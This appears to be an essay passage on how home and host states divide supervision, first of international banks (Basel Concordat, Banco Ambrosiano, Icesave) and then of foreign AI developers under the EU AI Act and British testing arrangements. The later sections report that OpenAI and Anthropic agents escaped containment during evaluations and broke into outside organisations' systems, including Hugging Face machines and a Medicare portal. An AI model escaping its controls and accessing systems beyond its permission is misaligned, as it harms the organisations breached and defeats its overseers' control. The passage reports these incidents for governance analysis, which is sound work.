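| Solvency of a subsidiary | Primarily host | Home and host jointly |
| Liquidity of a branch | Host in the first place | Host, unless the two agree otherwise; home watches the whole bank |
| Liquidity of a subsidiary | Host in the first place | Primarily host; home watches the whole group |
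| Foreign exchange positions | As for solvency and liquidity, but host alone for market order and the balance of payments | Home and host jointly |

A branch's debts are its parent's debts, so it cannot become insolvent by itself, and only the home supervisor, which sees the whole bank, can judge whether the branch is sound. Cash is more of a local matter, because a branch in London has to pay its customers during London hours, and according to the 1975 text only an authority on the spot can supervise this continuously. But the home supervisor has an interest too, since head office may be collecting the branch's spare cash or may have to send more in an emergency. A subsidiary has its own capital, which a host can inspect, but the home supervisor cannot ignore it because the parent may still feel a moral duty to rescue it.

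The Committee admitted in 1975 that it could not draw up clear-cut rules for every case. It also asked governments to relax the bank secrecy laws that stopped a host from passing reports to the home supervisor, and to let home supervisors inspect foreign offices. If a host would not allow such visits, the Committee said it should consider inspecting the offices itself and reporting its findings.

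### Banco Ambrosiano and the 1983 revision

The Concordat left a gap in supervision when a bank classed part of itself as something other than a bank. Banco Ambrosiano of Milan had about 80 subsidiaries, many of them in tax havens that did not cooperate with Italian supervisors. In June 1982 its chief executive, Roberto Calvi, disappeared, and the police found him dead in London. Investigators then uncovered between $1.4 billion and $1.6 billion in questionable foreign loans, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Italy*, a case study of the rescue. The Vatican Bank had signed letters of comfort for Ambrosiano's foreign subsidiaries. The Italian treasury minister regarded these as guarantees, but on 2 July the Vatican Bank refused to honour them.

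The Bank of Italy and a group of Italian banks lent Ambrosiano enough to stay open through July. On 6 August the authorities put it into liquidation, and a new bank took over its sound business. The rescuers left out the overseas subsidiaries. *New bank plan*, a newspaper report from that month, said that creditors had declared a Luxembourg subsidiary in default on up to $500 million. Neither Italy nor Luxembourg accepted responsibility for the subsidiary, partly because, as GAO explains, it was technically a holding company and so neither country supervised it as a bank.

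This helped persuade the Committee to rewrite its agreement. Under the Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), a home supervisor must make sure that someone adequately supervises any holding company in the middle of a banking group, or forbid the bank to have one. The revision also gave the home supervisor shared responsibility for supervising the solvency of subsidiaries, because the Committee had by then adopted consolidated supervision. Where a host supervises poorly, the home supervisor should extend its own supervision as far as it can, or discourage the bank from staying there.

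The Basel Committee still lists its 1983 revision of the Concordat, *Principles for the supervision of banks' foreign establishments*, as current. The revision covers only who monitors a bank. It expressly excludes central banks' role as lenders of last resort, and it does not assign the cost of compensating depositors. A home supervisor could therefore hold the main responsibility for a branch's solvency while the Concordat left open who would pay if the bank failed.

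### A branch and a subsidiary in the same failure

The legal form matters most to depositors when the parent fails. Suppose a bank's foreign office takes 5 billion in deposits, and the parent later collapses and pays its creditors 50 per cent of what it owes. For simplicity, assume depositors have no priority over other creditors and the office's local assets lose no value.

If the office is a branch, its depositors are creditors of the parent. They recover 2.5 billion and depend on deposit insurance in the parent's home country for the other 2.5 billion. Even if the branch made only good loans, those loans belong to the parent and help pay all its creditors.

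Now suppose the office is a subsidiary with 0.5 billion in capital of its own, so it has 5.5 billion to invest. It lends its parent 1 billion, the most the host supervisor allows, and keeps the other 4.5 billion in local assets. When the parent fails, the subsidiary gets back half of its loan. It then has 5 billion, which is exactly what it owes depositors, and its shareholders lose their whole investment.

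Much of this protection comes from the lending cap. If the subsidiary has lent its parent L billion, it is left with 5.5 − 0.5L billion, which covers the deposits only if L is 1 or less. A subsidiary that had lent its parent all 5.5 billion would be left with 2.75 billion, hardly better than the branch. The result also depends on the example's simplifications. With L at 1, depositors would be 0.45 billion short if the local assets also lost a tenth of their value. And if the local assets were long-term loans, the subsidiary could be solvent on paper but unable to pay depositors who all wanted their money on the same day.

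This protection limits the bank's use of the money elsewhere. Head office can freely use all 5 billion from a branch, but only 1 billion from the subsidiary. Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three large banks, had to choose between a branch and a subsidiary when it began collecting savings in Britain.

### Why Icesave was a branch

Iceland is outside the European Union but belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. A bank licensed in one country in the area could open branches in all the others without a new licence, an arrangement known as the European passport. The home state monitored a branch's solvency. Under a 1994 directive quoted in the EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2013), the home state's deposit-guarantee scheme also covered the branch's depositors. The directive's rationale was the link between supervising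 a bank and insuring its deposits. The link makes sense because a country that supervises badly then faces the bill. But the directive rested on the assumption that the home country's scheme could pay.

Around the start of 2006, rating agencies and analysts criticised Iceland's banks for having too few deposits relative to their lending. Iceland could not supply enough savings, so the banks looked abroad. The Special Investigation Commission's *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010), part of an official inquiry for Iceland's parliament, reports that Landsbanki placed its new internet savings accounts, Icesave, in its London branch in October 2006, although it already owned a British subsidiary, Heritable Bank. Heritable's staff ran the accounts from day to day, and its chief executive also managed Icesave, but the savers' legal claim was on Landsbanki in Reykjavik.

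Landsbanki's executives told the inquiry that a branch made it easier to move money to the rest of the group. British rules on large exposures, which limit how much a bank can lend to any one borrower, would have restricted such transfers from a subsidiary. For most of 2007 Icesave offered some of the best interest rates in Britain, and its deposits there peaked at about £4.9 billion.

Iceland did not have the money to back sums this large. The assets of its three large banks grew from 100 per cent of the country's annual output in 2004 to 923 per cent at the end of 2007, according to International Monetary Fund figures in the Special Investigation Commission's report. Global Insolvency's *Seeds Of Iceland's Crisis Sown Years Before Crash* reports that in mid-2007 Landsbanki's British branch held total deposits of £5.5 billion, while Iceland's central bank had foreign currency reserves of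 £1.2 billion. The guarantee fund had to hold only 1 per cent of the deposits it covered. In July 2008 *The Times* calculated that it had £88 million to cover £13.6 billion. The Commission found that the government had not changed the fund's rules as its liabilities multiplied.

### What the supervisors knew and asked for

Britain did have one important duty under this arrangement, which was to supervise the branch's liquidity. European law, like the Concordat, left this to the host. But the British supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had granted Landsbanki a concession, valid until 2011, that left the duty to head office and the Icelandic supervisor. The home authorities were not watching closely either. Iceland's central bank had stopped collecting separate figures on deposits in foreign branches, and its governors told the inquiry they had learned only in 2008 that Icesave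 money was flowing to Iceland.

After the British bank Northern Rock ran into trouble in late 2007, British newspapers began asking which other banks might be unsafe. Between 10 February and 22 April 2008 savers withdrew almost £1 billion from Icesave, about a fifth of its deposits. On 3 March the governor of the Bank of England and one of his deputies met Davíð Oddsson, who chaired the board of Iceland's central bank. An Icelandic memorandum of the meeting records that the British officials believed the deposits had mostly funded lending in Iceland. They worried that a run on Landsbanki could spread, and wanted to know how the Icelandic guarantee would work in practice.

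On 14 March the FSA discussed two remedies with Landsbanki. One was to end the liquidity concession, and the other was to move Icesave into Heritable, where Britain's guarantee scheme would cover it. Sigurjón Árnason, one of Landsbanki's two chief executives, told the inquiry that the FSA wanted the bank to transfer a fifth of its assets to Heritable at the same time. Landsbanki's lawyers recommended a transfer through the courts, which would probably take six months.

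The executives wrote to the FSA on 4 April that the transfer was urgent. By 24 April, when the worst of the withdrawals had passed, they described it as a medium- or longer-term matter. The FSA accepted this. On 29 May it ended the concession and required Landsbanki to keep 5 per cent of its instant-access balances, about £110 million, at the Bank of England. It set no limit on how much of the rest the branch could send to Iceland. On the same day Landsbanki's Amsterdam branch began taking Icesave deposits from Dutch savers.

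In July the FSA pressed harder, asking for Icesave to be in a British subsidiary by the end of the year, a £5 billion cap on deposits until then, and interest rates low enough to keep Icesave out of the best-buy tables. Landsbanki refused the cap. The FSA then demanded a 10 per cent reserve and threatened to use its formal powers. On 28 July the bank agreed in principle to the reserve, the cap and a transfer "within a reasonable timeframe". Three days later Árnason told Iceland's central bank that the new subsidiary would need an exemption from the rules on large exposures. The exemption would have removed much of the point of the transfer. If the subsidiary in the worked example could lend its parent 5 billion instead of 1 billion, it would be left with 3 billion for its depositors.

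Officials in Iceland also wanted the transfer. The head of the Icelandic supervisor called it the most important task at hand, and a central bank director warned on 7 July that the state could not take on the guarantee without risking bankruptcy. Yet later that month the supervisor complained to the FSA about how little notice the FSA had given Landsbanki. When a central bank governor asked whether regulators could force the change, a ministry official replied that they could delay a new branch but not prohibit one. On 31 July Oddsson told Landsbanki's chief executives, "The two of you can not bankrupt the nation."

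There is less evidence of what Dutch supervisors asked for. Halldór Kristjánsson, Landsbanki's other chief executive, recalled a director of the Dutch central bank telling him that guarantee funds were meant for occasional setbacks rather than the collapse of a whole system, so the Dutch authorities knew of the weakness. Landsbanki had also joined the Dutch guarantee scheme to top up the Icelandic cover, so part of the risk already fell on the Netherlands.

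The FSA could probably have done more with the powers it had. It was entitled to supervise the branch's liquidity from the start, and a much larger reserve in London would have protected savers without any change of legal form. But a tougher demand might also have started the run the FSA was trying to prevent. Kaupthing, another of the three large Icelandic banks, had a much easier time moving its Edge savings accounts from a British branch to a British subsidiary because it acted early. It moved them in early 2008, after the bad publicity, and at the beginning of March the subsidiary and its Isle of Man affiliate held only €89 million in Edge deposits. By the time the FSA insisted on moving Icesave, Landsbanki depended too heavily on the deposits to give them up.

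### October 2008

Landsbanki collapsed about three weeks after Lehman Brothers. The EFTA Court's judgment sets out the sequence:

- On 3 October the FSA issued a notice that in effect froze the assets of the London branch.
- On 6 October the Icesave websites stopped working and savers lost access to their money. Iceland's parliament passed an emergency law that allowed the government to create new banks and gave insured depositors priority in a bankruptcy.
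- On 7 October Landsbanki failed and the Icelandic supervisor took control of it.
- On 8 October the British government formally froze Landsbanki's assets under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. At first the order also covered funds relating to Landsbanki that Iceland's supervisor and central bank held in Britain.
- Between 9 and 22 October Iceland moved domestic deposits into a new state-created bank. Depositors at the foreign branches remained with the old one.

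Both governments were ring-fencing, which means keeping assets within their borders, out of reach of the rest of the group or of foreigners. Iceland protected the deposits its economy needed to function. Britain froze the assets that remained in London and did not lift its order until June 2009. A freeze can stop more money from leaving, but it cannot recover what a branch has already sent to head office.

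Late in 2008 the British government compensated retail savers in full, and the Dutch government paid each account holder up to €100,000. Both governments then sought repayment from Iceland, whose deposit guarantee fund was supposed to cover at least the first €20,000 per depositor. Global Insolvency reports that the bill came to €3.9 billion. *The outer reach of state obligations under deposit guarantee schemes* (Petursson and Sigurbjörnsdottir, 2013) notes that Iceland's government negotiated settlement agreements, which twice went to a national referendum. Voters rejected them both times.

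### The judgment in case E-16/11

The dispute then went to the EFTA Court, which hears cases against Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein under the single market's rules. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces those rules, argued that the 1994 directive required Iceland to make sure depositors actually received €20,000. In its view, an exceptional crisis could only extend the deadline for payment. The European Commission, Britain and the Netherlands supported this reading. The Commission pointed out that the directive's whole purpose was to deal with bank failures.

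Iceland replied that its duty was to set up a scheme and supervise it, while the banks had to fund it. If a state had to step in whenever the money ran out, banks would take more risks, and a banking crisis could bankrupt the country. Norway and Liechtenstein also rejected the idea of an automatic state guarantee.

On 28 January 2013 the court ruled for Iceland on all three of the Authority's claims. The EFTA Court's *Application of the EFTA Surveillance Authority in the case of Icesave dismissed* (2013), its press release, gives the reasons:

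- The directive did not oblige a state to ensure payment in a systemic crisis as large as Iceland's. If a scheme failed to pay, the only remedy the directive provided was for depositors to sue the scheme.
- Iceland had not broken the directive's ban on discrimination, because it had moved domestic deposits to the new bank before its supervisor made the declaration that brought the directive into effect.
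- The general ban on discrimination by nationality did not help either. The Authority had asked only for the €20,000 minimum. Paying that would still not have put foreign savers on an equal footing with Icelandic ones, so the court could not derive such a duty from a principle of equal treatment.

The court therefore never decided whether Iceland could lawfully protect all domestic deposits but not foreign ones. Sanchez-Graells, in *A bunch of perfectly useless deposit-guarantee schemes will do*, objected that the ruling greatly reduced how effective guarantee schemes could be. This is a fair criticism of the 1994 directive, although the court stressed that it was applying the law as it stood in 2008. The EU has since raised the guarantee to €100,000. Under a 2014 directive, the host country's scheme pays a branch's depositors on behalf of the home scheme, which must supply the money.

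The British and Dutch authorities later filed claims against the Icelandic fund, and by early 2016 Landsbanki's estate had repaid its priority creditors in full, so the final loss was much smaller than in the worked example. But savers had needed their money in October 2008, and most of them got it then only because two host governments paid costs that the passport rules had assigned to Iceland.

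### The subsidiaries that failed too

Moving Icesave into Heritable would have changed who insured the savers' deposits, but their bank could still have failed. Heritable went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, the same week Landsbanki collapsed. So did Kaupthing Singer & Friedlander, the British subsidiary that had taken over the Edge accounts.

At the end of September 2008, Kaupthing's subsidiaries held €4.2 billion in Edge deposits, €3.6 billion of it in Britain and the Isle of Man. Its branches held another €1.2 billion. The British subsidiary went into administration on 8 October. The Financial Services Authority later investigated how the subsidiary had managed its liquidity, given its relationship with its parent.

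A subsidiary can satisfy every capital rule and still depend on its parent for cash, computer systems or reputation. Depositors who read that Kaupthing is in trouble are unlikely to check which Kaupthing company holds their account. In the worked example, a run would force the subsidiary to find up to 5 billion at once, when much of its money might be tied up in loans it could not sell quickly. The 1983 revision rightly puts the host in charge of a subsidiary's liquidity, but the host has to check what would happen if the parent failed to provide the support it had promised.

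The advantage of the subsidiaries was that, when they failed, Britain did not have to ask another country to compensate their savers. The subsidiaries were British companies in British insolvency proceedings, and Britain's guarantee scheme covered their depositors. Within days, the British Treasury had moved most of their retail savings to the British arm of ING, a Dutch bank. But Britain had to protect those savers itself, so a small host with a weak guarantee scheme would gain less from insisting on a subsidiary.

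### How hosts responded

Hosts were free to demand more of foreign banks after 2008 because the Basel Committee's standards are only minimums. The Committee's current guidance, *Information sharing and cooperation* (2026), confirms that a subsidiary must meet the host's legal and supervisory requirements, and notes that some hosts also have requirements for branches.

The United States went furthest in requiring local capital. Under a rule the Federal Reserve adopted in 2014, a foreign bank with at least $50 billion of American assets outside its branches must place its American subsidiaries, but not its branches, under a single US intermediate holding company. This company must meet American capital standards, so it can absorb losses even if the foreign parent sends no help.

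Britain has remained open to branches, in keeping with London's role as an international financial centre. Its Prudential Regulation Authority, which took over bank supervision from the FSA in 2013, accepts branches that mainly serve companies and financial markets, but expects a foreign bank that takes substantial retail deposits to use a subsidiary. Since leaving the single market, Britain can apply this policy to banks from the European Economic Area, which it could not have done with Icesave.

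The EU kept the passport for its own banks and tightened the rules for foreign ones. A non-EU group with at least €40 billion in EU assets and more than one bank there generally has to hold those banks through an intermediate parent company in the Union. A 2024 directive extends this approach to branches, and most of its rules are due to apply from January 2027. A non-EU bank will generally need a branch in a member state to take deposits or lend there, and the branch will have to hold its own capital endowment and liquid assets. Supervisors will be able to require some branches to become subsidiaries. The 1975 Concordat mentions that some host countries already required branches to hold capital, mainly to make foreign banks invest locally and compete on equal terms with domestic ones.

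### The cost of trapped capital

Banks object that such rules trap capital and cash in places that may not need them. Suppose a bank has three foreign offices, each of which could lose 1 billion in a bad year, but no two have a bad year at once. If they are branches, the parent can cover them with a single reserve of 1 billion. If they are subsidiaries and every host demands full local cover, the group needs 3 billion. One subsidiary could even fail after losing 1.2 billion while the other two held 2 billion between them that their supervisors would not release. The bank will pass some of this cost on to its customers or lend less.

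Central bank minutes quoted by the Special Investigation Commission show that Landsbanki's executives took this drawback seriously. Kristjánsson told Icelandic officials in March 2008 that a subsidiary would be preferable but would use liquid assets less efficiently. Árnason told the central bank that the move would end the group's ability to draw on Icesave money. The bank had relied on this access, which a host removes when it requires a subsidiary.

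The argument for a shared reserve is strongest when losses rarely coincide and the parent would send the money where it was needed. Neither condition held for Iceland in 2008, when almost its entire banking system failed at once and its government put domestic depositors first. Hosts that expect this will probably seize what they can in a crisis, as Britain did, so a bank that counts on moving its reserve freely may be unable to when it most needs to. But holding capital locally leaves the parent with less to spend on a rescue. If every host demands full cover, each local company is better protected against a failure elsewhere in the group, but the group as a whole may be more likely to fail.

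## What a host state can require of a foreign AI developer

A British saver who opened an Icesave account in 2007 could see the website and the interest rate, but not what managers in Reykjavik were doing with the money. Similarly, a French hospital that uses an American model over the internet can see what the service does, as can the French state, but neither can see how the developer tested the model, how well it protects the weights, or what its staff are doing with a newer model. In this respect the service resembles a foreign bank's branch. Many bank supervisors would respond by asking for a subsidiary, but a subsidiary would do much less for the host of an AI developer.

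### Why a subsidiary would not contain the risk

Suppose France required the American developer to set up a French company with its own directors, servers and copy of the weights. French officials could then question the company's managers, seize its assets if it did not pay a fine, and switch off its servers.

A bank's subsidiary protects its depositors because money can be in only one place at a time. If the subsidiary holds a billion euros in Paris, the parent cannot lose that billion in New York. An AI developer's subsidiary would not give the same protection, because model weights can be in Paris and California at once. A question worded to make the Californian copy explain how to make a weapon would probably work on the French copy too. A sound local company would also not help if an unreleased model escaped from a test in California and broke into a French firm's network. Keeping the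 weights on French servers would give thieves one more place to steal them from.

Local capital could at least compensate victims, but France could get the same result more cheaply by requiring insurance.

A host state mostly lacks information about the developer and a way to act on it. It can require the developer to appoint a local representative, provide documents, give access to the model for testing, and report serious incidents, and it can restrict or end sales if the responses are unsatisfactory. The European Union has all five tools in one law.

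### What the AI Act demands

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Mistral, a French developer, comes under the same rules as OpenAI, so the EU can treat domestic and foreign firms alike, as bank supervisors should under Core Principle 13.

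Every provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market, must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The most advanced models carry extra duties because they may pose "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these risks, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the provider can argue otherwise. The provider of such a model must:

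- evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, sale or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack.

These duties regulate more of what happens at head office than most host supervisors of a bank branch would try to. They cover how a company in San Francisco guards its data centre, because a theft there would endanger Europeans too.

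Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. They file documents through the Commission's secure platform, including a framework describing how the company manages risk and a report on each model. A host can learn a good deal from these documents, but it is relying on the developer's own account.

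A developer from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a model on the market there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaching its obligations, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers that publish a model's weights are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

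A representative gives the host state someone to write to, but is a poor substitute for a branch manager, who at least knows what loans the branch has made. The representative may be a specialist firm with many clients, and it has no say over what the developer trains or releases. Its duty to resign is useful mainly because a resignation alerts the host state to a possible problem.

### One authority for 27 countries

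In the EU, the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and has given this work to the AI Office. National authorities help police the products that companies build on these models. The AI Office enforces the Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain practices for products that come from the model's own developer or form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce them for most other products.

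OpenAI deals with one host authority for its models in the EU, the AI Office, whereas Landsbanki had separate host supervisors in London and Amsterdam. A developer cannot avoid the AI Office by moving its European business from Dublin to Lisbon.

The providers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and these remain its first choice. If dialogue is not enough, it can request documents, information and access to a model to evaluate it. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

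Refusing to answer a request for information is itself punishable, as Stan notes. A separate regulation, in force since 10 August, covers how officials are technically given access to a model and how independent experts are chosen to help them. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* shows that the regulation also lets a company see the file and respond to preliminary findings in proceedings that may end in a fine.

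WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €200 million could therefore be fined up to 7.5 per cent of its turnover, while one with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

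Losing the European market would probably be worse for a large developer than the fine. But European hospitals and companies would also lose the model, so the threat to remove it from the market is most believable when a competitor sells something nearly as good. Removing a model from the market also does not retrieve weights that have already been published.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the responsible unit had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect. An earlier count by Pisonero Hernández for the news service Agence Europe was similar, with 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff working on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain considers the planned staffing inadequate and wants at least 160 people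 supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics. The European Commission allowed at most three from any one country, and the members include Americans, Canadians and a Chinese researcher, so a host short of expertise can recruit it from home states. The panel can also influence enforcement by issuing an alert about a model, which requires a simple majority. An alert allows the Commission to demand information, run evaluations and request measures, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

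### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks of gaining them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler describes its approach before August as very cooperative. In the requests, the Office assumed that companies had used the one-year grace period to prepare their documents. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties.

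The EU sent more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia requests for information on their safety and transparency measures (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). If the unit that had to read the answers still had 36 people, it had about one person per company.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports two speeches in October in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the questions. These covered evaluation by outsiders, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The summer's events had made the question about breaking out a practical one.

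Nemko, a testing and certification company, stresses that a request for information is not an accusation. Such requests would be routine in banking, and supervisors learn from them what normal answers look like. After one round of requests, the AI Office can compare how about 30 companies say they contain their models, which perhaps no other host has been able to do.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

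The AI Office then turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), more than 700 OpenAI agents escaped the company's internal controls, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. On 1 October OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have entered their systems. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and told the affected organisations on 27 July.

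Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to Constantin, the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story on 14 October. A host without legal powers would have had to rely on the voluntary documents.

The scientific panel had discussed loss of control at a special meeting on 9 October and contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

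In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

A home-country regulator was looking into the companies at the same time. In mid-October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the US Federal Trade Commission had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents. The FTC was concerned with harm to consumers, a different legal question from the EU's, but some of the same documents would probably help answer both.

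### Whether the Act covers testing and internal use

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious legal defence. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during evaluations. Lawyers argued in October that the Act therefore gives the EU no authority over a laboratory accident in California. If the accident breaks other laws, such as those against hacking, prosecutors can use them.

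Commission officials disagree. As Faisal describes their view, the exemption no longer protects the developer once an escaped agent has consequences outside the laboratory, for instance for Hugging Face's users in the EU. Stanciuc reports a slightly different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing law was adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026).

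The argument from effects is attractive as policy but has little support in the wording of Article 2(8), which contains no test of effects. The article does make an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their agents inside, so it would be odd to call an escape a real-world test.

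The risk-assessment argument is stronger. The Act requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale or use. A provider must also notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, which can be before release. These provisions would make little sense if the EU had no role before release.

Much may also depend on which model escaped. Faisal reports that Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. If a developer was already selling a model in the EU, a later test of that model may not count as taking place "before" it went on the market. The exemption fits the unreleased model much better. The Commission could therefore win on some incidents and lose on others.

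Internal deployment raises a similar problem, because a company that uses its own model to write code is no longer just testing it. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory statements that precede the articles, would generally exempt models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. That helps the Commission, but a recital cannot override an article, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development before release. A developer could therefore argue that a model it has never put on the market does not yet meet the definition.

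If the Commission does fine either company, the EU's courts can review the decision, so judges may eventually settle the question.

Under the narrow reading, only the home state could supervise a model before it is sold, and a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before then. In late 2026, the United States had no authority with a clear mandate to supervise models during that period. Europeans would have no legal protection until the model was released, although at least one of the models that broke into outside systems this summer had not been released.

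The broad reading also has a drawback. If the EU may question a Californian company about its unreleased models, so may India, Brazil and every other host that passes a similar law. If containment failed in one test, 20 governments could request information, and each would then hold sensitive details of how it failed. Even the 1992 Basel standards do not allow a host that distrusts the home supervisor to run a bank's head office.

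A reasonable position between the two would let a host demand to know about any escape that might have reached its territory, what caused it and what the developer has changed. The host would leave the conduct of the research itself to the home supervisor. Most of the AI Office's October questions would fall within this limit, but its request for information about every breach, including those with no European effects, goes further.

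The AI Office may want to go further. In January 2027 it will hold a workshop on embedded evaluators with employee-like access, such as those from METR at Anthropic. The European Commission's *Call for participants* suggests that such evaluators might see internal-only models, logs of internal deployment, and incident records. They would find weaknesses that tests of a finished model cannot reveal. By Faisal's account, Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The AI Office could have tested the public version of Claude for a month without discovering that. But if the lawyers are right about Article 2(8), the EU would probably need the developer's consent to send evaluators to examine an unreleased model.

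### Britain: testing without compulsion

The United Kingdom, a host to OpenAI and Anthropic, has taken almost the opposite approach to the EU's. It had no law on frontier models in early December 2026. Its AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff, tests advanced models, sometimes jointly with other countries' institutes. Developers give the institute access by agreement, and it cannot fine a developer that refuses, demand documents, or stop a sale.

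This need not be a serious handicap, at least while relations are good. Developers have let the institute test models before release, the stage at which the EU's legal powers are most in doubt. They also benefit, because the institute's staff find flaws that their own teams have missed. Engineers looking for help may say more than a company that expects a fine, which will have its lawyers read every answer.

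But the developer decides when the cooperation ends. It can offer a shorter test, withhold a version of the model, or release the model before the institute has finished. British officials may also learn of an incident late, as Australian officials did when they heard only in September that an OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare data portal in June.

Britain does have compulsory powers over some uses of AI. In January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X under the Online Safety Act, a law about online content, after people used X's Grok chatbot to make and share sexualised images of real people. Ofcom later said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating such images, because of the way the Act treated chatbots.

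The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has argued that a British frontier AI law must cover foreign firms. If Britain passes one, it could start with a duty to answer questions and report incidents. This would add little work for developers, since those selling in the EU already prepare much of the same material for the AI Office, and Britain could ask for copies. A power to ban a model would be harder to use, because Britain is a smaller market than the EU and a ban would immediately hurt British companies. The AI Security Institute's testers would still be valuable, because a regulator needs someone who can judge the safety reports it receives.

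### Who should do what

No treaty divides the oversight of AI developers between home and host states. The division in the table is an inference from the banking record and the EU's first months of enforcement. It follows the Concordat's reasoning that every activity should have a supervisor, and that the supervisor should be whoever can best see the activity and change it.

It also assumes that the home supervisor is competent. Where there is no competent home supervisor, hosts can try to supervise training and internal deployment from abroad, as the EU may be starting to do, or refuse to admit the developer's models until the home state provides one. Even a competent home supervisor would owe hosts some information about the work it does alone, particularly when a model escapes.

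| Activity | Who leads | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Home | The home supervisor can question the people who decide to start or stop a training run. If the data centre is in a third country, that country should let the home supervisor in. |
| Internal deployment | Home | The logs, the staff and the unreleased models are at head office. A host sees nothing until something goes wrong. |
| Security of the weights | Both | A theft anywhere puts the whole model at risk. The home supervisor checks the company's security as a whole, and each host inspects the data centres on its territory. |
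| Release | Both; home alone for published weights | The home supervisor judges whether the model is safe to release at all, and a host decides whether to admit it to its own market. A host cannot keep out weights that anyone can download. |
| Local use | Host | Local officials know their own laws, languages and hospitals, and can test the version of the model that people there use. |
| Local incidents | Both | The host can establish what damage occurred and help the victims. The cause is often at head office, where the home supervisor can order a correction that protects every country. |

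## Setting up a supervisory college

The home supervisor and the hosts all have a part in protecting a model's weights, approving its release and dealing with local incidents, so they need a regular way to work together. Supervisors of an international bank do this through a supervisory college. The home supervisor sets up the college, runs it and chooses its members. Membership has caused some of the sharpest disagreements between bank supervisors. Choosing members would probably be even harder for an AI developer's college, because a country can depend heavily on a model while bringing the developer very little revenue.

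### What a college can and cannot do

Supervisors of global banks have cooperated for decades, but they formalised many of these arrangements as colleges only shortly before the 2008 financial crisis and in the years after it. The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014) replaced a first version from 2010, partly to set more realistic expectations. The Committee's current guidelines, *Supervisory colleges* (2026), took effect in January 2026 and keep much of the 2014 wording.

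Under the guidelines, a college is a set of ongoing relationships among the supervisors of one bank, including every kind of contact from formal meetings to emails. Its main purpose is to give them a shared understanding of the bank's risks.

Colleges generally do not make decisions. If the Brazilian supervisor wants the Brazilian subsidiary of the Canadian bank to hold more capital, the Canadian supervisor and the supervisor of the bank's Singapore branch cannot outvote it. The Brazilian and Singaporean supervisors also cannot order the Canadian supervisor to raise the capital of the whole group. Each supervisor keeps its legal duties, even when another supervisor does some of the work.

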